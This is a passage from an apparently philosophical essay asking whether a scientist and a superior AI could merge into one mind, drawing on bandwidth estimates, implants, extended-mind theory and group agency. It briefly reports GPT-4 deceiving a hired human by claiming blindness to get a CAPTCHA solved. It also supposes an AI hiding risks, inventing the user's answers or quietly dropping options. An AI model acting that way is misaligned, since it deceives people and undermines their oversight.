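Zheng and Meister deny that there is such a mind. They estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second, and introduce the idea with the game Twenty Questions, which has the same arithmetic as the scientist's session. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must be choosing from about a million things, or 20 bits. Choosing takes a few seconds, so the rate is at most about 10 bits per second.

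A person's information rate in an activity can be estimated from how many outcomes they could have produced and how long they took to settle on one. Differences that don't affect the task, such as how hard someone hits a key, count as noise. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Each character of English carries only about 1 bit, because a reader who has seen the start of a word can often guess the rest, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. She relies on this predictability too, and slows down sharply when she has to copy random letters.

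| Activity | What the estimate counts | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, at about 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | One of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |

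The cube helps answer Musk's point about fingers. The champion spent about 5.5 of his 12.78 seconds looking at the cube and the rest turning it with his eyes covered. If his hands were much slower than his mind, looking should have taken much less time than turning. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck, because people take in information for a task at about the same rate as they act on it. Zheng doubted the first few estimates, but then found similarly small numbers for almost every behaviour they checked.

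The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's survey includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. The speech figure falls when researchers allow for context, since someone following a conversation can predict much of what comes next. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word was, given the words before it, and found a rate of about 13 bits per second for ordinary conversation. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain their stimuli were and how long people saw them, and put the capacity of cognitive control at 3 to 4 bits per second. These estimates differ by a factor of ten or so, but the optic nerve's rate is at least hundreds of thousands of times higher than any of them.

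Some critics think the estimate leaves out most of what a brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called it "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious ones, such as walking, could run at much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Zheng and Meister consider a related possibility, that large amounts of information enter the brain unnoticed and shape it over time. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes. If the kittens' brains adapted perfectly to seeing edges within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, they learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This calculation covers one kind of learning and can't rule out others.

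Matt Angle of Paradromics presses the objection furthest, though the company builds implants with high data rates and has a commercial interest in showing that people need them. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle calculates that even a crude description of a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints, 10 possible positions for each, and 10 updates a second. Angle also imagines a fairground game in which players throw a basketball through the left hoop when they see a cat and the right hoop when they see a dog. Each throw expresses one bit. A player could convey the same bit by saying "left" to a robot, but would miss everything that made the game worth playing.

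This is a good argument for restoring sight and movement, because a spoken description is a poor substitute for eyesight, but it has little to do with thinking about electrolytes. Angle accepts the low rate for decisions, even though doing so goes against the company's interest. He writes that if an implant could read everything a person wanted to do, a 100-bit-per-second telephone modem from 1959 could transmit it without loss. He adds that reading such a small message may still take a very good implant, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate.

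Jiang raises the stronger objection that all these measurements come from things people did with ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never shows up in behaviour. Jiang leaves open how large this stream is, but doubts that it is vast. The brain evolved to control muscles, which work at a fixed pace, and its rhythms have stayed much the same across mammals whose brains differ several-thousandfold in size.

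### What implants have managed so far

Zheng and Meister list two implants whose users had lost the ability to write or speak normally. One, from 2021, turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. The other, from 2023, turned attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute. That is about 5 bits per second, calculated the same way as for the typist, but the real rate was lower because the system got 23.8 per cent of the words wrong. This is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise spell out sentences letter by letter. Angle says implants now match average typing and texting speeds, which would make them only as fast as a terminal.

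Devices that need no surgery are further behind but catching up. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the magnetic fields of volunteers' brains while the volunteers typed sentences they had just memorised. The software got 29 per cent of characters wrong on average and 18 per cent for the best participant. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured the mouse at roughly 5 to 6 bits per second and Brainfingers at less than 0.5, though results from one product are little evidence of what the best implants can do.

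People can also write faster without getting any more information out of the brain. Łysoń (2026), in *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji*, describes ChatBCI-Assist, which a team at Rutgers University built for people with the paralysing disease ALS. A language model suggests messages and the user picks from a screen, so each message takes fewer decisions. The words come faster because the AI supplies more of them. A user could double her words per minute while contributing fewer bits to each sentence, which a headline about typing speed would not show.

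### A working day in bits

At 10 bits per second, a person who never paused would produce 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, in an eight-hour day. For the typist, that is 57,600 words. An AI that wrote 50 words a second, in prose as predictable as hers, would write 1.44 million words, or 900 kilobytes, in the same eight hours, which is 25 times as much. A hundred copies running at once would write 2,500 times as much.

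If an implant could raise her rate tenfold, she would produce 360 kilobytes a day, and a single copy of the AI would write only two and a half times as much as she did. That would be a real change, but ten copies would still write 25 times as much. niplav makes the same point about supervision, arguing that implants offer only a constant factor while AI keeps improving. If an implant makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, they lose that advantage once the AI becomes twice as capable.

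To follow what the AI is doing, she would also have to read what it writes. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to Xie and Alanwar, so she could read 114,000 words in eight hours, or 8 per cent of one copy's output. Reading ten times faster would let her cover almost 80 per cent. But her eyes already deliver words faster than she can understand them. An implant that only delivered them sooner wouldn't help, and one that made her understand them sooner would need the upgrade to the rest of the brain that Bostrom described.

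Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, derives a similar limit for consent. The amount of processing that can go into consent is *g*(Φ, *I*), where Φ is the brain's own processing capacity, *I* is the information passing between brain and machine, and *g* rises with both. The brain has to handle everything that passes, so *I* can't exceed Φ. The capacity for consent therefore can't exceed *g*(Φ, Φ), however powerful the machine becomes. This result depends on Kitamura's assumption that whatever makes consent valid must happen in the user's brain. Someone who thinks the scientist's mind already includes the AI would reject that assumption, but would then have to explain how the AI's processing could count as her agreeing to something.

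The scientist's session with the AI doesn't come close to these limits. Her twenty answers contain 20 bits, which would take two seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate. If she thinks about each question for half a minute, the session takes ten minutes and runs at about 0.03 bits per second. She spends that time deciding things like whether a shorter battery life would be worth a lower price, not typing, and each decision yields one bit however long it takes. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much her answers matter. One "no" that rules out a cheaper compound could affect the electrolyte more than everything else she types that month.

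The claim about rate therefore fails as an argument for merging, at least for people who can already speak or type. niplav concludes more broadly that most proposals for merging through an implant are proposals for faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can probably do everything a person with an implant could, such as giving the AI feedback or inspecting how it works, only more slowly. niplav disclaims expertise in neuroscience, but the argument depends mostly on the premise that a person could contribute by typing whatever she could contribute through an implant.

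### Shorter delays

Delay matters a great deal for movement, because a robotic hand that responded half a second late would be hard to control. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on an MIT website, describes brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease that adjust themselves within 10 milliseconds. The 2023 speech implant processed brain activity in slices of 50 milliseconds, but its total delay was longer because software still had to work out the words. Small savings can also add up in fast games such as Tetris, where an implant that spared the player the step of selecting the button could make rotating a shape three times as fast.

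The scientist would gain much less. If an implant saved two seconds on each of her questions, it would save 40 seconds in a session in which the AI might search for hours.

A very short delay could still change what working with the AI is like. People can redirect their attention within a fraction of a second, as drivers do between the mirror and the speedometer. An AI that responded that quickly could add to the scientist's train of thought before she had finished it, and she might well mistake the addition for her own idea. This is the best case for Musk's "I got it". But software that completes a programmer's code as she types already does something similar through a keyboard. A mind also doesn't seem to require short delays, since Lucy's slow memory was still hers, so speed may only make the AI's ideas easier to mistake for one's own.

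### Thought before words

The estimates of human bandwidth measure what people do, such as pressing keys, recalling cards or speaking. They can't show whether anything valuable is lost before that point, so they can't test the claim that an implant could reach thoughts before they become words.

There is good evidence that thinking doesn't always need language. Xie and Alanwar point to people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language but can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others are thinking. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook, which the speaker and listener look up in slightly different copies. For a common noun such as "penguin", researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people, who each assumed that everyone else shared theirs. Putting something into words can even damage the memory of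 it, since people who describe a face are sometimes worse at recognising it afterwards.

The scientist's hunch about last March's odd sensor reading may be like the face. She can type that she suspects the sensor, but perhaps not the half-remembered pattern that made her suspicious. If an AI could read that pattern, she could contribute something that she couldn't convey by typing, no matter how much or how fast she typed, so niplav's premise fails here.

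No existing device can do this. As *Superintelligence, Superintimate* explains, today's best speech implants record from the areas that control movement and intercept the command to speak, after the person has chosen her words. Researchers have used brain scans, without surgery, to reconstruct the gist of sentences that people only imagined, but this too was language, and participants could defeat the software by thinking about something else. Bostrom saw a deeper obstacle, which is that brains have no common format for concepts, so nobody can copy an idea from one brain to another like a file. An AI might get round this by learning one person's format over many years. But to check whether it had read her correctly, it would usually have to ask her, and she would usually answer in words.

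Even if neural integration worked, what software can read in a brain would not be the same as what a person means to express, Jiang warns. A word may be active because the person is about to say it or because she has just rejected it. She may also prepare a movement and then cancel it. Jiang argues that the person has to recognise such a state and authorise it as her own before it counts as her contribution.

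For example, the implant might detect that she is uneasy when the AI proposes a certain compound. The AI could ask whether she is worried about toxicity, and she could say yes. She would then have expressed a view she might not have formed without help, much as the speaker groping for a word accepted "abstruse" when a colleague offered it. Recognising a thought can be far easier than finding words for it, and this help is the most attractive thing an implant could offer her. But she would still confirm the thought at the ordinary human rate, which a terminal could handle.

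The AI could also skip the question and quietly drop the compound. In that case her brain state has changed which electrolyte is chosen, but she hasn't decided anything. Her unease might have been about toxicity or a phone call she had that morning. An implant would therefore give her a kind of influence that a keyboard can't, but she might exert it without knowing.

An implant that writes to the brain could also give the AI a new kind of influence over her. niplav warns about this in the same essay that describes merging as faster interaction. People have had a long time to learn to resist manipulation through speech, but they have had no practice resisting direct manipulation of their neurons.

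The reply about bandwidth therefore leaves the implant only one advantage, access to thoughts before they are put into words, which is different from the advantage Musk complained of lacking. Such access may not always require an implant. A close friend can often tell from the scientist's face that she dislikes a plan before she says so, and may even know why before she does. The friend is reading her thoughts without words, yet nobody would say they had become one person. An AI with an implant might read far more than a friend could, but its advocates would still have to explain why reading someone's thoughts in greater detail would make the reader part of that person.

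## The argument that the AI remains another agent

The friend who reads the scientist's face has her own aims and judgements, and may think a plan is good even though the scientist dislikes it. If a superior AI also has its own aims and judgements, it might remain a separate agent however closely it is connected to the scientist, in which case neither a terminal nor an implant would merge the two.

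David Chalmers, who co-wrote the paper about Otto's notebook with Andy Clark, gave a 2024 lecture titled *Does Generative AI Extend the Mind?* He asked when language models and similar systems could extend the human mind. According to Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers*, he said that as social AI systems become more agent-like, they will "decreasingly extend the mind".

This need not conflict with the 1998 paper, which allowed that a waiter could hold a customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, because the waiter plays that part only while he supplies what the customer would have said himself. If he starts recommending the fish because he thinks the customer eats too much meat, he is using his own judgement and is less like the customer's memory. The same could happen gradually with an AI. Chalmers ended the lecture by suggesting that pursuing agency in robots may be in tension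 with both efficiency and morality. Anyone who hopes to extend their mind with an AI has a further reason to hesitate before making it more of an agent.

### An AI that asks the questions

In "The Extended Mind", Otto uses a notebook as his memory, and it never asks him questions. A search engine is less like part of its user's mind than the notebook is, because it returns things she never knew, in an order that a company has chosen. But she still decides what to ask and what to do with the answer.

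An AI that asks the questions has to do more than a search engine. Before it asks the scientist whether a faulty sensor could explain last March's odd reading, it has to work out that it lacks some information, that she could probably supply it, and that her answer might affect the search. She may never learn how it reached any of these judgements. The AI consults her to fill a gap in what it knows, as Otto consults his notebook.

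The AI's choice of questions also limits what she can tell it. When it asks whether she would accept a shorter battery life for a lower price, it has already chosen battery life and price as the things to trade. A yes or no answer can't convey that she would rather accept a heavier battery. A colleague who wrote the agenda for a meeting would have a similar influence, and we would attribute it to the colleague rather than to the people attending. In *Generative midtended cognition*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo likewise consider working with generative AI closer to social cognition than to the classic cases of extended cognition, though not equivalent to social cognition.

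### Whether the AI has aims of its own

Some philosophers deny that language models are agents. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that an autonomous agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third, and describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". If they are right about the scientist's AI too, she is not dealing with a second autonomous agent.

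In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes a middle position. He argues that language models are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning roughly that one can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) quotes Chalmers's remark that such states are "cheap", since one can interpret even a Roomba vacuum with a map as having beliefs about a flat and a desire to cross it. Congdon objects that a concept this broad reveals little about language models in particular.

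The self-driving laboratory, in which an AI controls a robotic platform, is closer to the scientist's case. It proposes hypotheses in chemistry or materials science, then designs and runs experiments to test them. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier argues that an agent is something that things can be "up to", and asks whether anything is up to such a laboratory. The laboratory works independently, but people have often fixed in advance how it generates hypotheses and designs experiments, so one could also call it a high level of automation. Van Lier does not settle whether it is an agent.

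The scientist may not need to settle this question. She needs to know whether the goals and estimates that best explain the AI's behaviour can differ from hers. If its training rewarded results that users approved quickly, it might leave out a risk that would have made her hesitate. She would then have to consider whether it was withholding something, as she would with a contractor who is paid by the job but not with a Roomba. She would need this caution even if the AI didn't generate the goal of quick approval itself.

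Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, rejects the choice between treating AI as an agent and as a mere tool. Developers train language models on human writing and adjust them using human feedback, so the models carry human purposes into new settings. Noller concludes that they are part of human agency. But Noller also accepts that the models introduce new purposes when they filter, rank and generate content, and discusses the worry that many digital systems serve corporate interests that conflict with their users'. The scientist's AI may therefore have been shaped by human purposes that are not her own.

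### Memory and testimony

If the AI is another agent, then what it tells the scientist is testimony. Barnett's *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* illustrates how testimony differs from memory with a detective who studies some clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. He later tells the chief of police, without recalling the clues. The clues are still his reasons, because memory has preserved his belief along with its basis. The chief's reason is that the detective said so, perhaps together with what the chief knows about the detective's reliability. Years later, the detective has forgotten the whole case and finds his conclusion in an old diary. He is now in the chief's position, because he believes the conclusion only on the basis that he read it in the diary.

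Similarly, the scientist believes that the electrolyte will work because the AI says so and has been right before. That can be an excellent reason, but it depends on the AI being sincere as well as competent. When people rely on their own memory, they normally consider only whether it is accurate. She also owes the AI credit for the discovery, as she would a colleague. She can become less dependent on the AI by working through its reasoning until she is convinced by the reasoning itself, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did with Claude's algorithm. With a superior AI, this may take years or be beyond her.

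Suppose she consults two AIs with equally good records on two different compounds. One has done the chemistry properly, and the other has made a mistake she can't detect. On Barnett's account, she is equally justified in believing both, because her evidence doesn't favour either. Memory works differently, because forgetting her evidence would not make two beliefs equally justified if she had reached one from good evidence and the other from bad.

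This doesn't refute the extended mind thesis. Barnett doubts that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but grants that if it is, the reasons recorded there are Otto's even while he isn't reading them. By the same logic, if the AI is part of the scientist's mind, its calculations could be among her reasons. But unlike Otto, she would never have known those reasons, even if an implant made the result feel like a memory.

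Barnett rejects a simpler way to distinguish memory from testimony, based on who is to blame for an error. On that account, if a careless witness misleads someone, the witness may be at fault, whereas a person who remembers her own hasty conclusion has only herself to blame. Barnett imagines a diary with two entries, one that its owner wrote for good reasons and one that she wrote for bad reasons. She has since forgotten the reasons for both. The bad entry is her own fault, but when she reads the two she has no reason to trust one more than the other, so whether she is justified in believing something is a different question from who is to blame if it is false.

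So the scientist could be justified in trusting the AI and still have to answer for approving an electrolyte that catches fire. If the AI is separate from her, others, including its developer, may share the responsibility. Christian List's *Group agency and artificial intelligence* tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like companies, might themselves be responsible under certain conditions. If she and the AI had merged, its mistake would be more like a mistake in her own arithmetic, and she could no longer say that it had misled her.

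### Partners and group agents

Two agents can work together without becoming one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses what makes this more than a heap of individual acts. The philosopher Michael Bratman's answer is that the participants' intentions fit together in a particular way. As Butterfill sets out his conditions, two people share an intention to do something if:

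- each intends that they do it;
- each intends that they do it because of both their intentions, and through plans that mesh, meaning that both plans can succeed together;
- all of this is common knowledge between them.

To be the scientist's partner, the AI would have to intend that the two of them find the electrolyte, not merely that someone find it. It would fail this condition if it would invent her answers whenever that was quicker than asking her. Their plans would also have to mesh. If she wants laboratory tests before deciding on a price, and the AI plans to set the price first, they need to resolve that conflict.

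*Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a review of Bratman's work, describes a further condition of mutual responsiveness, in which each partner adjusts to what the other intends and does as they pursue a common goal. The session meets this condition unevenly, because the AI can adjust its search after each answer, but the scientist sees too little of the search to adjust to it.

Bratman first developed his theory for small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. In his lecture slides, he describes these as "duets and quartets rather than orchestras with conductors". The scientist can reject the result, but the AI decides almost everything that happens before she sees it, so it is unclear which of them has authority over the other. Van Lier describes a person and a language model as one collaborative agent, in which the person supervises by writing prompts and giving feedback.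 In the scientist's session, however, the AI asks most of the questions, and she supervises mainly at the end.

Agents who share an intention in Bratman's sense remain separate rather than merging. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* explains joint action through the ability to plan that individuals already have, and the plans remain theirs. An implant might help the scientist and the AI coordinate faster, but they would still be two agents.

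List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can itself be an agent. Pauer-Studer (2014) describes their account as functionalist, meaning that something is an agent if it has a method of turning representations of the world, together with motivations, into action. Companies, governments and universities can have such methods, and can reach conclusions that differ from those of their members.

For example, suppose the scientist, the AI and a colleague have to decide whether to approve an electrolyte. They agree to do so only if it is both safe enough and cheap enough.

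| | Safe enough? | Cheap enough? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI | Yes | No | No |
| Colleague | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group follows the majority on every question, it contradicts itself by judging the electrolyte safe and cheap enough but refusing to approve it. It could avoid this by voting only on safety and cost and accepting the conclusion that follows from those votes. But it would then approve an electrolyte that two of its three members would reject, which is one reason to regard the group as an agent in its own right.

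The scientist and the AI could form a group agent if they kept a shared record of their goals and findings, had a way of resolving contradictions in it, and acted on it over time. One session that ends with her approval hardly qualifies, but a small company they ran together for ten years might. The company would then be a third agent, in addition to the scientist and the AI.

### One agent made of two

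In *The Bounds of Agency*, Carol Rovane (1997) defended the more radical possibility that several human beings could together be one person and that one human being could contain several. According to a review of the book in *Metapsychology*, John Locke identified a person with a point of view on experience, whereas Rovane identifies a person with a rational point of view, a set of thoughts and actions held together by a commitment to certain norms.

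An agent is committed to what Rovane calls overall rational unity. It ought to resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what they imply, and rank its options consistently, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. It has to work out what would be best, all things considered. The agent's boundary determines which things it must consider. People create that boundary by taking on projects that require this sort of unity, and biology doesn't fix it.

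Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, gives the example of a philosophy department designing a PhD curriculum. If its members simply argue and vote, then when a student asks about a requirement, they can only answer that the vote went that way. They could instead pool all their relevant thoughts and work out what those thoughts jointly support. The department would then have reasons of its own. On this account, the thoughts each member contributes belong to the department's point of view, and the member's remaining thoughts may form a separate agent that is "somewhat smaller than human size".

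To become one agent in this sense, the scientist and the AI would have to commit themselves to a project and treat each other's considerations as premises in a single deliberation. The AI would no longer treat her worry about toxicity as a customer's preference to satisfy, and she would no longer assess the AI's calculations as testimony. Any clash between her worry and the calculations would be an inconsistency that the single agent ought to resolve. The session in version A falls far short of this, because she contributes 20 bits in answer to questions that the AI chose, and most of what the AI considers never reaches her.

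A philosophy department can deliberate by talking and circulating documents, so a terminal could in principle connect the scientist and the AI well enough for them to form one agent. An implant without the commitment would leave two well-connected agents. Rovane (2006) writes in a shorter essay, *Why do individuals matter?*, that people engaged in any joint endeavour achieve some degree of the unity that characterises a single person. The scientist and the AI could therefore move some way towards being one agent without getting there.

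Even a completely successful merger would probably include only part of the scientist. Her thoughts about her family, her other research and the company that makes the AI could belong to a smaller agent outside the merger. That agent might be the only one still able to ask whether the AI deserved her trust, because the merged agent would treat the AI's calculations as its own.

It is also unclear whether an AI could make the commitment. Rovane holds that a commitment is more than a disposition to behave in certain ways. An agent can be committed to a standard and fail to meet it, as long as it treats the failure as a reason to criticise itself. An AI might be more consistent than any human without holding itself to a standard of consistency. A functionalist could answer that detecting and correcting one's lapses is also a causal role, which an AI could play.

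### Whether agency stays with the conscious part

Tomczyk (2023), in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*, accepts that thinking can extend into an artefact but denies that agency can. An autonomous agent must experience itself as the source of its actions and understand the content of its own mental states. In a system made up of a person and an unconscious artefact, only the person meets these conditions. Tomczyk imagines Otto committing a crime that he remembers only through his notebook. If the agent were Otto plus the notebook, a court would have to punish both. Tomczyk thinks it makes sense to punish only Otto, because only he is aware of what he did.

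Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza disagree. They consider someone who wears a necklace that makes an annoying noise when it senses the wearer drinking alcohol. If the necklace fails and the wearer gets drunk, they think it would be unfair to judge the wearer as though the necklace had never been part of their self-control. Tomczyk agrees that losing a deeply integrated device changes the agent, but replies that a human being was making the decisions all along. This seems right about the necklace, which only reacts to alcohol, but a superior AI might propose every option its user considers.

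Tomczyk uses an argument from Chalmers to argue that consciousness stays inside the person. Chalmers suggests that information is conscious when it is directly available to the processes that control a person's behaviour as a whole. Information in a notebook is available only indirectly, because it has to pass through the eye and the visual cortex before it reaches those processes. In version A, information on a screen reaches the scientist by the same route, but in version B an implant might deliver it straight to those processes. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has less reason to rule out extended consciousness in version B, although a direct connection would still not prove that the AI's processing had become part of the scientist's experience.

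Tomczyk's conclusion also depends on the AI not being conscious, and the paper explicitly excludes artefacts that have their own intentions. If the AI were conscious and experienced itself as the source of its actions, it would be an agent too by the same reasoning. There would then be two agents, unless a single consciousness included both. If the AI isn't conscious, the scientist is the only agent, which rules out both a merged agent and the AI being a second agent.

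An unconscious AI can be another agent only if agency doesn't require consciousness. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) accepts that companies, courts and states can be agents but tentatively argues that they have no conscious experience. If he is right, an AI could also be an agent without being conscious. But so could a group made up of the scientist and the AI, so separating agency from consciousness also removes one objection to a merger.

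### Being of two minds

Even if the AI has its own aims, a defender of merger can reply that a single person often has conflicting aims too. Rovane has sometimes wanted to be the kind of person who wants to attend political rallies, but she dislikes crowds and has never felt any immediate desire to go. She doesn't conclude that one of these attitudes belongs to somebody else. On reflection, she decides that she ought to do some worthwhile political work, and that since rallies are only one form of it, she may as well choose one she doesn't dislike. If the scientist wants the least toxic electrolyte and the AI favours the one that works at the lowest temperature, perhaps they are like one person who is torn. Musk expected disagreeing with an implanted AI to feel like this.

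The reply succeeds against the simple claim that separate aims make separate agents. It doesn't show that the scientist and the AI are one agent, because separate people also disagree. On Rovane's own account, her conflict is within one agent because both considerations belong to the same deliberation and she is committed to settling what they jointly imply. Being connected doesn't by itself give the scientist and the AI that commitment. The scientist can reject the AI's electrolyte and give the problem to another laboratory without either of them being irrational.

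The defender can find some support in Chalmers's later work, where he argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the underlying model or the hardware. Unlike a human colleague, who has a life outside the laboratory, this entity might exist only in its exchanges with the scientist. Over many years, its aims and hers could become so dependent on each other that she could no longer tell which of them had first cared about toxicity.

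But the entity's habits of judgement would still come largely from a model that many other conversations share. If the developer retrained the model, the AI might begin to favour cheaper compounds overnight, even though nothing in its work with the scientist had given either of them a reason to. People's preferences can also change for reasons they don't understand, such as after an illness, but it would be unusual for another organisation to be able to deliberately change one side of the scientist's supposed inner conflict, and do the same to thousands of other users at once.

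## The argument that the human becomes a part of the machine

When a company can retrain an AI for thousands of users at once, it is hard to picture that AI as an addition to any one user's mind. It may be more accurate to picture a single large system with thousands of people attached to it. On this view, the scientist and the AI could really merge, but the AI would do the thinking and she would be one of the things it used for thinking.

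### Turning the extended mind around

Most defenders of the extended mind put a person at its centre. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (Smart, 2017) quotes Andy Clark's hypothesis that thinking can spread into the environment while the organism, and especially its brain, remains the core and most active part. Clark calls cognition "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". Otto fits this description because his notebook does nothing until he opens it.

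Paul Smart thinks the internet makes the opposite arrangement possible, in which a machine's processing passes partly through human beings, who then belong to the physical machinery that carries it out. He calls this human-extended machine cognition. He describes our devices as "plug points" through which people connect to online systems and those systems can connect to people. A terminal is already a plug point, and an implant would be another.

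The roles can easily reverse, so that a human extends the machine. VizWiz lets blind people send a photograph from their phones and get a description from strangers in nearly real time. Smart sees an obvious parallel with Otto's notebook. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) mentions that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, hired a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and told the person it was visually impaired. If the strangers on VizWiz extend a blind person's sight, the hired human seems to have briefly extended GPT-4's.

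The parity principle gives the same result for the scientist when applied in reverse. Suppose the AI had a software module containing the laboratory's maintenance records, and used it to check whether a faulty sensor could have caused last March's odd reading. The module would clearly count as part of the AI. Now suppose the records are missing, so the AI sends the question to the scientist and uses her yes or no exactly as it would have used the module's. If only the job matters, and not the location or material of whatever does it, then she is part of the AI's thinking too, at least while she is answering.

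Smart expects two objections. Some people will deny that machines can think, and he replies that many materialist philosophers would accept that some non-biological system could. Others will doubt that people are suited to being parts of a machine. He answers that the internet has made human beings an almost constant resource, which a machine can draw on much as a person draws on the objects around her. This answer works better for a crowd, in which somebody is always awake, than for one scientist who goes home in the evening.

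She also meets only some of the conditions Clark and Chalmers set for Otto's notebook. The AI may consult her regularly and reach her easily during working hours, but it needn't accept her answers automatically. If she says the sensor was faulty, a superior AI would probably check this against its other evidence, as it would with any witness. It is more likely to take her word that she would accept a shorter battery life for a lower price. So she is most clearly a component when the AI defers to her, and being a component in this sense gives her more influence over the result.

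Machines can also rely on people who are not parts of them. Smart (2017), in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, gives the example of Amazon and Netflix, which make recommendations by tracking what their customers choose instead of analysing every product in detail. The customers make the computer's problem easier, but Smart doesn't count them as part of the mechanism that solves it. This is Rupert's embedded view of people, applied to machines. The scientist seems closer to being a part than Netflix's customers are, because the AI asks her a question in the middle of its search and uses her answer. A critic who thinks Otto's notebook is outside his mind will still deny that she is part of the machine.

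A further difficulty is that the scientist has aims of her own. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) follows Hernández-Orallo and Vold in writing A[E] for an agent A that a device E extends, and A+E for two agents who act collectively. The brackets are appropriate only if E is not autonomous. Saying that the scientist has become a component amounts to writing AI[scientist], but she is autonomous, so the rule gives AI+scientist. Chalmers's remark that AI systems extend the mind less as they become more agent-like would then apply to people too. A defender can reply that her autonomy is hardly involved in the session, because the AI takes only a yes or a no from her. On this account, only her answering becomes part of the machine.

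### Global brains and extracted skills

Schneider's Global Brain Argument holds that very capable AI systems, cloud platforms and connected devices will form one or more networks that process information and pursue goals on a global scale, and that people will become nodes in them. A node is anything that supplies sensory input to the network or computes a function for it. A camera filming a beach is a one-way node, because it sends pictures and receives nothing back. People can be two-way nodes, or "d-nodes". Someone could become a d-node through a brain chip, but a phone is enough, and Schneider thinks many social media users already are d-nodes. The platform adjusts to what they look at, and what it shows them next affects what they feel and believe.

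By this definition the scientist is a d-node in both versions. But the definition is too broad to show that she is part of a mind, since even the beach camera is a node. Schneider treats being a node and being part of a mind as separate matters. She feels that using a laptop isn't enough to extend a person's cognition into the network, but that an implant that worked as part of a brain region could be. She can't tell whether a global brain exists yet, though she expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue.

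Two of her observations also apply to small networks. The first is that when cells came together to form complex organisms, each cell lost freedoms it would have had alone, and the organism became more efficient. This loss is called dissolvence. Similarly, the scientist can discuss electrolytes in any words she likes, but she has only two possible replies when answering the AI. The second observation is that a person may not know which network she is a node in. Several networks can use the same app for different purposes, so the scientist could be answering questions for a system she has never heard of.

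*The Extracted Mind* (Loock, 2024) proposes that advanced tools can extract cognition from people instead of extending it. On this hypothesis, thinking normally takes place within the person, but some states, processes and skills can move into a tool. Extension and extraction may look the same while the tool works. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app and finds her way around the city very competently, but would have negligible navigation skills without it. They treat the app as extending her, which seems fair because she learned the city through it and had no earlier skill to lose. Extraction would better describe a driver who once knew every street and has since forgotten them.

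### The slow part

An AI doesn't have to be superior to use people as components. GPT-4, for example, got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Superiority matters because it changes whether the AI or the person limits what they can do together. niplav argues that the AI is the limit while it is worse than people at most of a task, and that the person becomes the limit once the AI is better. The person thinks at a different speed, and the AI may have to translate increasingly alien concepts into ones she can follow.

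Suppose the AI's search takes ten hours and the scientist spends ten minutes on her twenty answers, which is less than 2 per cent of the total time. If a later AI searches a hundred times faster, it needs six minutes, and she accounts for more than 60 per cent. If the next one is ten times faster than that, it needs 36 seconds, and the pair takes almost 18 times as long as the AI would alone. An implant would hardly help, because she spends most of her ten minutes deciding on her answers rather than typing them.

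A laboratory might accept the delay if the scientist's answers led to a better electrolyte, and experiments can test whether people improve an AI's results. But if they don't, systems without a person could outcompete systems with one, as niplav warns. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous AI agents. The scientist and her AI might first displace chemists who work alone, and then lose to a laboratory whose AI works without a scientist.

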